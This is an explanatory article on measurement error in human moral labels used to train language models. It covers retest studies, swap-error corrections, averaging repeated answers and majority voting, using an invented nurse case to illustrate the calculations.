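# Repeated labels, several wordings and repeated items as remedies for unreliable moral labels

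## What a moral label measures and how it goes wrong

A moral label is a recorded verdict on a described action, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", or a number on a scale. Researchers collect these labels from people, often paid online workers, and train language models to predict them. Each label is an unreliable measurement. A person who answers the same question again on another day sometimes gives the opposite verdict, and a change of wording can shift the answers of a whole group. The three main remedies are to collect more labels on each case, to ask about a case in several wordings and on several scales, and to show some cases twice to find out who is answering carelessly. All three take money away from coverage, the number and variety of cases in a dataset. Whether they are worth it depends on which error the labels contain, which in turn depends on what the labels are supposed to measure.

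### From a case to a training example

A case is a short description of a situation or an action. A rater reads the case and answers a question about it. The format is the wording of the question and its response scale, and a label is one rater's answer about one case in one format. A learning algorithm then adjusts a language model to output the label as often as possible when given only the text of the case.

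In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced a dataset called ETHICS. For its section on everyday morality, workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk wrote pairs of short first-person scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which he does not. Other workers labeled the scenarios again from scratch, and the team threw out those with low agreement. The researchers then took language models already trained on general text and trained them further on the remaining labeled scenarios to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have done what he did.

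Researchers also reuse labels, so a rater's mistake may end up in a training set made years later by people who never worked with raters. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. They drew on several older datasets and used semi-automatic rules to multiply the examples. For instance, they took a worker's statement that it is kind to protect the feelings of others, changed "kind" to "rude", and paired the new statement with an answer rejecting it. In this way, one mistaken label can become several mistaken training examples. Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, merged ETHICS with two other datasets into entries that each hold a scenario, a moral framework and a label. Where an entry had no label under some framework, a smaller model trained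 on the existing labels supplied one.

Chatbots learn from a slightly different kind of label. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model, a network that gives a text a single score, then learns to reproduce these choices. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) points out that such methods all ultimately depend on labels from people, or on language models that simulate people.

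The example from here on is an invented case. A nurse tells a family that a dying patient felt no pain, though he did. Raters answer yes or no to the question "Was it wrong of the nurse to tell the family this?" In this example, 80% of people have the settled view that it was wrong, and 20% have the settled view that it was not. A settled view is the one a person keeps returning to when rested and thinking clearly. These percentages are assumed, not taken from a survey, so that we know the true state of opinion in advance and can see exactly how far a set of labels departs from it.

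### Four sources of error

Some departures come from the rater's temporary state. A person who condemns the nurse's lie on most days may pick the other answer when tired, distracted or just back from a funeral. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, call this within-person error. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, who asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, speak of temporary moods and whims. These influences push answers in different directions at different times, so the error is random and shrinks when many answers are averaged. The answers must come from separate occasions or separate people, because two answers given ten minutes apart are affected by the same mood.

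Raters also differ from one another in lasting ways. One may be severe about everything, while another is usually lenient but will not forgive this particular lie because he watched his own father die in pain. Whether these differences count as random or systematic error depends on what one averages over. Systematic error pushes all answers to a question the same way, so averaging does not remove it. Asking the severe rater fifty times yields fifty severe answers, so within one person the severity is systematic. Across many people drawn at random from the population of interest, severe and lenient raters appear in their true proportions, and the chance differences average out. They do not average out when the pool is unrepresentative. Hendrycks and colleagues collected their data from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Their pool may fairly represent opinion in those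 countries, but it is a biased sample of humanity, and adding more raters from the same pool cannot remove that bias.

The wording of a question can bias the answers. "Did the nurse deceive a grieving family?" encourages raters to say yes, while "Was the nurse right to spare the family?" encourages sympathy for the nurse. This error is systematic because the wording pushes everyone who reads it in the same direction, so collecting more answers to the same question makes the biased figure more precise without correcting it. The section on wordings and scales covers how large these effects are in practice. Missing details in the case can also cause errors. The nurse case leaves out whether the family had asked about pain and whether the patient wanted them to know. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where the instructions leave the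 answer open, from impossibility, where the material lacks the information needed to answer. If nearly all raters fill a gap in the same way, the error is systematic. If they fill it in different ways, they will seem to disagree about morals when they have judged different versions of the story.

The last source of error is carelessness. The rater has not read the case properly, so the answer hardly depends on it. Some workers try to game the task, but Harvey and colleagues also describe raters who are careless in good faith, such as a tired rater who goes by keywords. Clicking yes and no at random adds random error. A worker who always clicks the upper button, or marks every case containing the word "lie" as wrong, adds systematic error. If many workers share the habit, averaging their labels does not remove this error, just as it does not remove the error from a slanted question.

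Chew and colleagues put part of this into a formula. For rater i, case j and occasion t,

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where Y stands for the answer, μ for the true label of the case, β for error that comes from the difficulty or ambiguity of the case, ρ for the rater's stable tendency and σ for the noise of the occasion. The sum lies on a hidden continuous scale, and a further function turns it into the probability that the recorded answer is correct. A small disturbance therefore matters most where that probability is near one half, and hardly at all where the rater finds the case obvious. The formula has no separate term for the wording of the question. If every rater sees the same wording, its slant ends up inside β, where nobody can tell it apart from the difficulty of the case itself. Only a second wording could separate the two.

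### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) calls these two kinds of error noise and bias.

Reliability has two forms that are easy to confuse. Test-retest reliability is one rater's agreement with himself over time, usually measured by the flip rate, the share of repeated questions that he answers differently the second time. Inter-rater reliability is agreement between different people. If every rater in the nurse case always gave the same answer, test-retest reliability would be perfect, but two raters drawn at random would agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for both saying "wrong" plus 0.2 × 0.2 for both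 saying "not wrong"). A project manager who looked only at agreement between raters would see a noisy dataset, even though every label accurately records what its rater thinks.

High agreement can also mislead. Harvey and colleagues warn that raters may agree because they all misread the concept or follow unclear instructions in the same way. The "grieving family" wording would probably raise agreement on the nurse case, and it would make the labels worse. The distinction between consistency and validity also applies to language models as judges. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tests whether a model's verdict changes when the options are reordered and, separately, whether it changes when a user gives a slanted account of events.

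Labels can also lose validity when researchers reuse accurate ratings to measure something else. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, present UniMoral, a dataset in which raters chose an action and then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each of four ethical principles was to their choice. Zeng and Mai reused these ratings, converting 1 and 2 to "not morally correct" and 4 and 5 to "morally correct", and dropping the 3s. But a rater who gives the principle of following rules a 1 may only mean that rules did not affect the decision, not that the action was incorrect by the rules. Repeating the ratings would not fix this mismatch.

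### Three things a label might be for

So far "error" has meant a departure from the truth, which we have left vague. The target, or what a label is meant to measure, can be at least three different things.

A moral label can be meant to measure the correct answer, whatever people think. Jiang and colleagues separate the claim that people think abandoning babies is bad from the claim that abandoning babies is bad, and they say that Delphi is built on the first kind of claim. They mention, without endorsing it, how a moral realist, who thinks moral claims can be true independently of opinion, might get from opinions to truth. Many people's guesses at the number of marbles in a jar average out close to the real number, and many moral judgments might likewise converge. Averaging works only if the guesses miss in different directions. If the glass magnifies, everyone guesses too high, and the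 average is too high as well. The marbles can also be counted, but there is no agreed way to check the answer about the nurse. An expert's verdict on the nurse is of limited help, because it is one more label unless there is some independent reason to trust it.

A more modest target is the population's view. This could be the majority verdict, which for the nurse is "wrong", or the proportions, which give a soft label of 0.8. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) keeps the proportions. Its dataset of dilemmas from an internet forum records the level of consensus among commenters on each one, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity. For their longer scenarios, also from a forum, Hendrycks and colleagues instead kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, which would have excluded the nurse case. If the target is the population's view, it may even make sense not to ask raters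 for their own opinion. In the part of ETHICS that ranks situations by pleasantness, workers answered from the point of view of a typical American.

The target can also be one person's settled view, as it would be for a decision aid tuned to a particular doctor. UniMoral suits this purpose because Kumar and Jurgens recorded each rater's moral and cultural profile along with the answers. They asked "Which action would you choose?", whereas Boerstler and colleagues deliberately asked who should get the kidney, not whom the participant would give it to. The two questions may reveal different views, since a person can think that the nurse should have told the truth and admit that he would have told the same lie. A person may also have no settled view. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone indifferent between two patients can pick one today and the other tomorrow without making a mistake.

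The choice of target changes the error count even when the labels stay the same. Suppose 100 raters, drawn fairly from the population, each judge the nurse once under a neutral wording. Suppose also that the swap error, the probability that a recorded answer is the opposite of the rater's own view, is 10%. Of the 80 raters who think the nurse did wrong, 72 record that view and 8 record the opposite. Of the 20 who disagree, 18 record their view and 2 record the opposite. This gives 74 labels of "wrong" and 26 of "not wrong".

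| Target | What counts as an error | Errors in the 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, if the nurse did act wrongly | a label of "not wrong" | 26 |
| Correct answer, if the nurse did not | a label of "wrong" | 74 |
| Majority verdict | a label of "not wrong" | 26 |
| Population's proportions | a gap between 74% and 80% | 6 percentage points |
| Each rater's settled view | a label its own rater does not hold | 10 |

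Label accuracy, the probability p that one label matches the target, is thus 0.74 when the target is the majority verdict and 0.90 when it is the rater's own view. Better rested raters would bring the 10 errors in reporting their own views towards zero, but the 26 mismatches with the majority verdict could not fall below 20, because 20 raters honestly disagree with the majority.

Adding raters would not close the 6-point gap. Swaps happen at random, but they take 8 labels from the larger group and only 2 from the smaller, which moves the larger group's share towards one half. Even with ten thousand raters, that share would still be near 74%. Averaging over many people recovers the majority verdict here, but it recovers the exact proportions only if someone also estimates the swap error and corrects for it.

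Much of the disagreement about "noisy" moral data is about what the labels should measure. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that standard methods mistake a plurality of views for error, and that dataset makers construct a single "ground truth" through their choices. This criticism is fair for the 18 raters who hold and record the minority view, whenever the labels are meant to measure the population's proportions or each person's own view. It does not apply to the 10 labels that the raters who gave them would reject. Chew and colleagues allow for both differing views and mistaken labels by giving each rater his own true value, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the stable difference between that rater's reading of the case and the shared one. An error is then a departure from μᵢⱼ. They applied this to logical inference between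 sentences, not to morals, and counted a label as an error if the rater rejected it when shown it again two months later with his original explanation.

### Which remedy fits which error

Disagreement in a dataset looks much the same whatever its source, but Harvey and colleagues stress that the right remedy depends on the source: retraining or removing raters helps when they fail to follow instructions, but not when the question is unclear. The same holds for the remedies considered here. For example, additional labels for a case can come from the same rater on another day or from other people, and these two kinds of repetition reduce different errors.

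| Remedy | Error it can reduce | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More labels from the same rater on other days | the rater's passing state | the rater's lasting leaning; the slant of the question |
| More labels from different raters | passing states; random clicking; an unlucky draw of raters | a lopsided pool; the slant of the question |
| Several wordings and scales | slant peculiar to one format | slant common to all the formats; a lopsided pool |
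| Repeated items, meaning cases shown twice to the same rater | carelessness, once inconsistent raters are removed or count for less | careless habits that give the same answer each time; the slant of the question |

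## Asking the same person the same question again

Researchers can find out how much random error a moral label contains by asking the same person the same question twice and checking whether the answers match. Psychologists routinely check their questionnaires this way, but Boerstler and colleagues complain that surveys of moral preferences in AI research almost always ask each question only once. In the few studies that did repeat questions, people often changed their verdicts on hard cases but seldom on easy ones.

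### How often people change their verdicts

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save several people by causing the death of one, such as a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions so fewer people would recognize the stories. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check, so gross carelessness probably explains little of what they found.

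The correlation between first and second ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean that the second ratings followed perfectly from the first. An earlier yes-or-no study by Helzer and colleagues also arrived at 0.66, although that figure compares each person's average over five dilemmas, and averages should be steadier than single verdicts. A correlation does not show how many people changed sides, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted them. On average, 14% of participants crossed the midpoint, recommending the act in one week and rejecting it in the other. Another 11% moved onto or off "neither". The share who changed sides depended on the dilemma:

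| Dilemma | Participants who changed sides |
|---|---|
| Killing a patient for his organs | 8% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railroad car | 10% |
| Smothering a crying baby to save a group in hiding | 12% |
| Luring a shark away from five swimmers toward one | 16% |
| Killing a fellow hostage so that the others can escape | 16% |
| Diverting poison gas from five workers to one | 20% |

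The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so these were not small shifts around the middle of the scale. More than half of the participants reversed at least one verdict, but only about 5% reversed three or more, so excluding the least consistent raters would leave most of this error in place.

Boerstler and colleagues repeated their questions many more times, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should get a kidney. In the larger of the two studies, six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The researchers recruited 82 people and analyzed the 52 who answered at least half of the questions. For each pair, they measured a person's stability as the share of answers that went to the patient that person chose more often. Stability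 averaged at least 99% on three pairs with an obvious answer and 86% to 88% on three contested pairs, where individuals ranged from 50%, an even split, to 100%. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 people, stability was higher on the pairs meant to be contested, at 90% to 95%, but only one of those pairs really divided the participants.

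Haste does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. On every contested pair, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they made it, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. Boerstler and colleagues also used each person's choices to estimate the weight they gave to factors such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. The closer the two patients scored under a person's own weights, the less stable the answers were. We would expect this if small random influences matter most when a person is nearly undecided.

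Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment on a larger scale. Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions. They departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight listed features favored one patient and the eighth favored the other. People who return to a survey are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, so labels from workers who take part only once may be less stable.

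### Departures from the usual answer and the flip rate

The 14% of reversals in the dilemma study and the roughly 14% of unusual answers on contested kidney pairs look like the same result, but they measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared two answers and counted how often they differed, which is a flip rate. Boerstler and colleagues counted single answers that departed from a person's usual one. Two answers differ when one is usual and the other is not, and this can happen in either order. If a person gives the usual answer with probability s, then

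flip rate = 2s(1 − s)

With s = 0.86 the flip rate is 24%.

That figure holds only if everyone is equally unstable. If half of the raters never vary and the other half give their usual answer 72% of the time, average stability is still 86%, but the flip rate is zero in the first group and 40% in the second, which makes 20% overall. Differences between people lower the flip rate by twice the variance of s. Stability on the contested kidney pairs had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, which lowers the flip rate by about 4 points. Some of that spread is chance, because each person answered a limited number of times, so the true flip rate probably lies between 20% and 24%.

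Having few repeats also inflates stability scores. If someone tosses a coin ten times, the more frequent side comes up 62% of the time on average. With only two tosses, the average is 75%. A stability of 75% is therefore compatible with pure guessing if each person answered twice, but not if each answered twenty times.

### Working out the swap error

A flip shows that one of the two answers was wrong, but not which one. Estimating the swap error t from flips therefore requires a small model, which Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) provide in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two profiles, such as two political candidates, whose features the researcher varies at random. The kidney questions have the same form. Clayton and colleagues reran eight published political studies and, after five choices, showed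 each respondent the first pair again with the columns switched. Even moments later, respondents picked the same profile only 73% to 81% of the time.

Suppose a respondent has a fixed view and each answer is swapped with probability t, independently of the other. The two answers agree if both are faithful, which has probability (1 − t)², or if both are swapped, which has probability t². Adding these gives

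agreement = 1 − 2t(1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = (1 − √(1 − 2(1 − agreement))) / 2

The equation has a second solution above one half, but that would mean people usually report the opposite of what they think. At 75% agreement, t is about 0.15. A quarter of the repeated questions get conflicting answers, but only about 15% of the individual answers are wrong, because one wrong answer in a pair is enough to create a conflict.

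| Cases | Reported result | Flip rate | Swap error (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney pairs with an obvious answer | 99% usual answers | about 2% | about 0.01 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas, a week apart | 14% crossed the midpoint | 14% | 0.08 |
| Contested kidney pairs | 86% usual answers | 20–24% | 0.11–0.14 |
| Political profiles, moments apart | 73–81% same choice | 19–27% | 0.11–0.16 |

The value for the dilemmas is the roughest because the scale let people answer "neither", whereas a yes-or-no question would have made them choose.

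All of this depends on the independence assumption, which is that once we know the respondent's view, the first answer doesn't help predict the second. Memory is the most obvious threat to it. A rater who recalls his first answer and repeats it will look reliable even if that answer was a slip, and the computed t will be too low. None of the 9,472 respondents in Clayton and colleagues' study reported noticing that a question had come back, even when the survey asked them to explain how they had chosen. But those respondents saw tables of candidates' features, which are easier to forget than a story about a nurse who lies to a grieving family, so a builder of moral datasets can't assume that raters will miss the repetition.

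A mood that lasts through both answers, or a detail that the rater misreads both times, has the same effect as memory. Longer gaps between the questions reduce these problems but leave more time for a real change of view, which lowers agreement and makes t too high. Differences between raters also distort the result. If half of the raters never swap and half swap 30% of the time, the average swap error is 15%. But raters then agree with themselves on 79% of repeats on average, from which the formula gives a swap error of 12%.

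Consistency also depends on the kind of question. In a separate survey, Clayton and colleagues asked people to choose between candidates and to answer plain questions about the same policies and parties, then repeated everything about a week later. The choices between candidates matched 79.5% of the time, and the answers to the plain questions matched 87% to 97% of the time. There is less evidence that raters would answer moral questions more reliably if asked about general principles instead of whole situations. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected retest correlations for a well-known questionnaire made up of general moral statements, and these ranged from 0.46 to 0.82, not clearly better than for the dilemmas. Even if general questions did give steadier answers, the labels would measure something else, because a rater can consistently think that honesty matters and still be torn about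 the nurse.

### Correcting the share of verdicts

Once t is known, Clayton and colleagues can correct the share of people who appear to hold a view. If the true share is π, the observed share consists of the people who hold the view and report it, plus those who do not hold it but report it by mistake:

observed share = π(1 − t) + (1 − π)t

Rearranging gives

π = (observed share − t) / (1 − 2t)

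In the nurse example, suppose 80% of people still think the nurse did wrong, but the swap error is now 15%. Of 100 raters, 80 hold that view and 68 of them record it. Of the other 20, 3 record "wrong" by mistake, so the dataset contains 71 "wrong" labels. The correction gives (0.71 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80, the true share.

This removes the pull of random swaps towards an even split, which adding more raters could not do. But it corrects only the total, so 15 of the 100 labels are still wrong and nobody knows which. That is a serious problem for a model of each individual rater, though it hardly matters for a soft label that records the population's proportions.

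The correction also magnifies chance error. With 100 raters, the observed 71% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Dividing by 0.70 widens this to about 13 points, even if t is known exactly, which it usually is not. If the 75% agreement comes from only 100 repeated questions, t could plausibly be between 0.09 and 0.21, and the corrected share between 76% and 87%. It therefore makes sense to pool repeats from many cases to estimate t more precisely.

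Pooling has its own risk, because t differs between cases. Clayton and colleagues found that the content of realistic profiles made no systematic difference to reliability, so they use a single t for a whole survey. A single t does not suit a moral dataset that mixes obvious and contested cases, since kidney choices were 99% stable on obvious cases but only about 86% stable on contested ones. Suppose 5% of raters label a plainly harmless act as wrong. With t = 0.15, the corrected share would be minus 14%, which is impossible, so this value of t does not fit the case.

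The correction also requires people on both sides to swap equally often (statistically, swap error and opinion must be uncorrelated). Suppose the nurse's critics are confident and swap only 5% of the time, while her defenders are hesitant and swap 30% of the time. The observed share of "wrong" is then 82%, which is already slightly too high. Repeated questions would yield 84% agreement and a t of about 0.09, and the correction would raise the share to 89%, making it less accurate than the uncorrected figure. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing how often people who first answered "wrong" and people who first answered "not wrong" change their answers, and testing whether equal swap rates could have produced the difference.

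### What a second answer adds

Repeating a question can also improve the label itself, because the person's two answers can be averaged. Most of the research on this concerns factual questions, where the true answer is known. In 2008 Vul and Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with a larger sample in *Measuring the crowd within again*. In both experiments, averaging two immediate guesses gave a squared error about 8% smaller than the first guess alone. When the second guess came three weeks later, the improvement was about 18% in the original experiment but only 10% in the replication. The benefit of waiting is therefore less certain than the small benefit of averaging.

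A second person helps more. van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analyzed nearly 1.2 million guesses from competitions in which visitors to Dutch casinos estimated how many objects were in a large container. Five or even ten guesses from one person, averaged, were less accurate than two guesses from two people. To explain this, van Dolder and van den Assem split each error into a bias shared by everybody, a lasting bias of the individual and noise that is new each time. Write b for the shared bias, τ² for the variance of individual biases and σ² for the variance of the noise. The expected squared error of an average of m guesses is

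b² + τ² + σ²/m for one person, and b² + (τ² + σ²)/m for m different people.

Asking one person repeatedly doesn't remove that person's bias, as with the severe rater asked fifty times. In the casino data, τ² was about twice σ². If we set σ² at 1 and ignore the shared bias, the error is 3 for a single guess, 2.5 for two guesses from one person, 2 for infinitely many guesses from one person, and 1.5 for one guess from each of two people.

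Repeats were more useful here when they were further apart in time. Averaging two guesses entered at once cut the squared error by 16% to 18% compared with a typical single guess, while averaging two guesses made more than five weeks apart cut it by about 30%. Players chose their own timing, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits the idea that someone who has forgotten their first guess answers more like a different person would.

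Instructions can partly substitute for forgetting. In 2009 Herzog and Hertwig told participants to assume that their first estimate was off, think of reasons why, and guess again. According to Scientific American's *You Know More than You Think*, this achieved about half the gain of averaging with a second person. But such prompts can backfire. Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* describes later experiments in which people made worse second guesses after considering whether their first was too high or too low. Such prompts also suit moral labels badly, because a rater who follows an instruction to assume that his verdict on the nurse was mistaken argues for the other side instead of reporting what he thinks.

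How far the casino results carry over to moral verdicts depends on the target and on how much people disagree. Suppose the target is the population's view of the nurse, with 80% against her and a swap error of 15%. We could collect 100 labels by asking 100 people once or 50 people twice. Asking 50 people twice estimates the population's share only as precisely as asking 72 people once. New raters help more when opinion is evenly split, where the equivalent falls to 67 people. If everybody holds the same view, there are no lasting differences between people to average out, so a second answer from the same person on another day is worth as much as an answer from someone new.

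If the target is one person's settled view, as for a doctor's personal decision aid, the ranking is reversed. The doctor's own answer about the nurse matches her settled view 85% of the time, while a random stranger's answer matches it only about 63% of the time, averaged over doctors on both sides. Repeating the question is then the obvious remedy, but with a yes-or-no format, a second answer leaves overall accuracy at 85%. If the two answers agree, they are right 97% of the time, but if they conflict, which happens in about a quarter of cases, one can only toss a coin. The second answer does show which cases are doubtful. A third answer breaks the ties and raises accuracy to 94%, and five answers reach 97%, provided they come from separate occasions. If a doctor has no settled view, repeats can't reveal one, but her answers will approach an even split, which is useful to know.

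People may be less consistent as individuals than they are in this example. Boerstler and colleagues trained small models to imitate participants' kidney choices. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73% to 75%. The gap of about six points is surprisingly small if people have their own moral outlooks, but it probably understates how much they differ. Each single-session model learned from about 60 choices, whereas the models compared across people learned from all of a person's sessions and so contained less noise. Even for an artificial participant who always followed a fixed rule, the session models agreed only 88% to 89% of the time.

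### Changed answers and changed minds

The analysis so far counts every change of answer as an error, but some raters may have changed their minds. A rater who condemned the nurse on Monday may have talked it over with a friend who works in a hospice and concluded by Friday that the lie was kind. Averaging her two answers would then mix a view she has given up with the one she now holds, and the swap error would include changes that are not errors.

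Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by bringing back 241 of their participants for a third round. About 16% said they had changed their mind on at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking had little or no connection with who changed. The odds of reversing a verdict were about five times as high for people who had already reversed it once. The researchers conclude that the changes did not generally persist and were mostly not due to reasons.

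If answers were independent draws around a fixed tendency, half of all reversals would reverse again the next time, however noisy the person is, because a third answer is equally likely to match either of two conflicting ones. If all reversals were lasting changes of mind, very few would reverse again. Between the second and third rounds, 12% of answers reversed. Combined with the fivefold odds, this suggests that about a third of the earlier reversals reversed again. The calculation is rough, since the odds come from a model that adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas, and some people moved to "neither". But a third is between the two benchmarks, so much of the change looks like noise, and a fair part of it lasted at least another week, though people may not have had a reason for it.

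Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each of their 404 participants' choices in each session. They measured how consistently each person answered repeated pairs and how stable that person's fitted models were from session to session, then split the participants at the median of each measure.

| | Steady models | Shifting models |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
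| Unsteady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with steady answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better labels, or they might have grown tired and started to skip information, which would favor the earlier ones. The 55 people with unsteady answers but steady models kept weighing many features in much the same way and wavered on close calls. The 153 people whose answers and models were both unsteady seemed to change the weights themselves. Keswani and colleagues admit that one cannot tell from choices alone which of these changes are legitimate. Random answers would also make the fitted weights vary, particularly with only 60 choices per session, so a shifting model is weak evidence of a shifting outlook.

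AI models trained on a single person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher among the 153 least steady people than among the 147 steadiest. For one language model, GPT-2, trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. Bad learning does not account for all of this, because the researchers checked the predictions against further answers from the same unsteady people. Even a model that had captured someone's settled view perfectly would be counted wrong whenever that person departed from it. For the least steady group, predictions also usually got worse the more questions had passed since the training session. Constant noise would have kept the error rate flat, so either these people's views drifted or they answered more and more carelessly.

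*Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference paper, gives more direct evidence that second answers can be improvements. In its main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases twice on a six-point scale. The distances between the two ratings in each pair were added up to give an inconsistency score from 0 to 25. Random error alone would leave the average score unchanged in the second round, but the average fell in all three groups. Inconsistency fell by an average of 23% among people who saw the cases one at a time again, 38% among people who saw each pair side by side, and 48% among people who also saw their own earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

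People correct some of their inconsistent ratings when they get the chance, and they correct more when the comparison is easy to see. But 37% of the pairs that received inconsistent ratings at first were at least as inconsistent the second time, including some that participants had openly recognized as inconsistent. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) found that they do, which limits how much asking raters to check themselves can help. Greater consistency also doesn't guarantee better labels, because someone who judged one case well and a matching case badly can become consistent by changing the good judgment.

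People can learn to label by labeling. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 annotators marked techniques of social influence in dialogues. Each labeled 30 texts at the start and the same 30 again after about 175 others. The second time, they worked faster and usually wrote more detailed comments, and the psychologists and communication experts among them noted more possible consequences. The annotators were recognizing techniques, not making moral judgments, but the result suggests that when raters are still learning the instructions, a project should prefer the later label to an average of the two.

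Later answers are not always better, however, because repetition can make raters more lenient. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) reports this effect in an experiment with 607 American online workers. A rater who reads the nurse's case for the fifth time may be more lenient simply because the lie has become familiar. Many raters who see the same case repeatedly would drift in the same direction, so repeating questions to reduce random error would introduce systematic error.

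A project can separate some of these possibilities by changing what it asks. To measure the swap error, it can repeat the question unannounced on another day, without showing the rater her first answer. If the two answers conflict, it can then show her both and ask which she stands by and why. Her reply is probably the best available evidence of her settled view, but it is not independent of her earlier answers, so including it in the agreement formula would make the raters look more reliable than they are.

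## Collecting labels from more people

When the goal is to estimate a population's view, a label from a new rater usually adds more information than a second label from the same rater. The simplest way to combine labels from several people is a majority vote. Its advantage over a single label depends on how accurate each label is and whether raters tend to make the same mistakes.

### The accuracy of a majority vote

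Suppose the target is the majority verdict on the nurse. As before, 80% of people think she did wrong and the swap error is 15%, so a random label matches the majority verdict with probability p = 0.71. A vote among three raters is right if at least two record "wrong". All three do so with probability 0.71³ = 0.36, and exactly two do so with probability 3 × 0.71² × 0.29 = 0.44, with the factor of 3 included because any of the three could be the dissenter. The vote is therefore right 80% of the time.

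For any odd number n of raters who err independently, the accuracy of the vote is

q = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where k is the number of raters who match the target and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. An odd number rules out ties. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, used this formula to study label quality before they turned to its effect on trained models.

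| Label accuracy (p) | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 0.55 | 57% | 59% | 63% |
| 0.71 | 80% | 85% | 93% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 99% | 99.97% |

To see where these differences come from, imagine adding two raters to a group that has already voted. They can change the verdict only if the group was split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the losers. This helps if the group was wrong and hurts if it was right. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

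gain from two more raters = (2p − 1) × C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ

where n is the number of raters who have already voted and m = (n + 1)/2. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list an equivalent formula.

Near p = 0.5, the factor 2p − 1 is close to zero because two more labels are almost as likely to overturn a right verdict as to correct a wrong one. Below 0.5, the factor is negative, and each additional pair makes the vote less accurate. Near 0.9, close votes are rare, so more labels have few errors to correct. Going from one label to three still cuts the error rate from 10% to 3%, but the next eight labels cut it by less than 3 percentage points. Going from one label to three helps most at p = 0.79, where it raises the vote's accuracy by almost 10 percentage points.

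Closely divided cases need the most raters. If only 57% of people thought the nurse did wrong, a 15% swap error would bring p down to 0.55, and a vote would need about 270 raters to be right 95% of the time. The result would also be less useful, because a majority verdict doesn't show that nearly half the population disagrees.

A doctor's own answer is a better guide to her settled view than even a large vote of other doctors. Her answer matches that view 85% of the time. The majority vote of eleven other doctors matches it about 76% of the time, averaged over doctors on both sides. Adding more voters cannot raise this average above 80%, because 20% of doctors disagree with the majority.

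### The Condorcet jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, in 1785. If each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct one of two options, and voters err independently, then a majority becomes more likely to be correct as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. The theorem assumes that a correct answer exists, that each voter is more likely than not to choose it, and that errors are independent. All three assumptions are open to doubt in moral cases.

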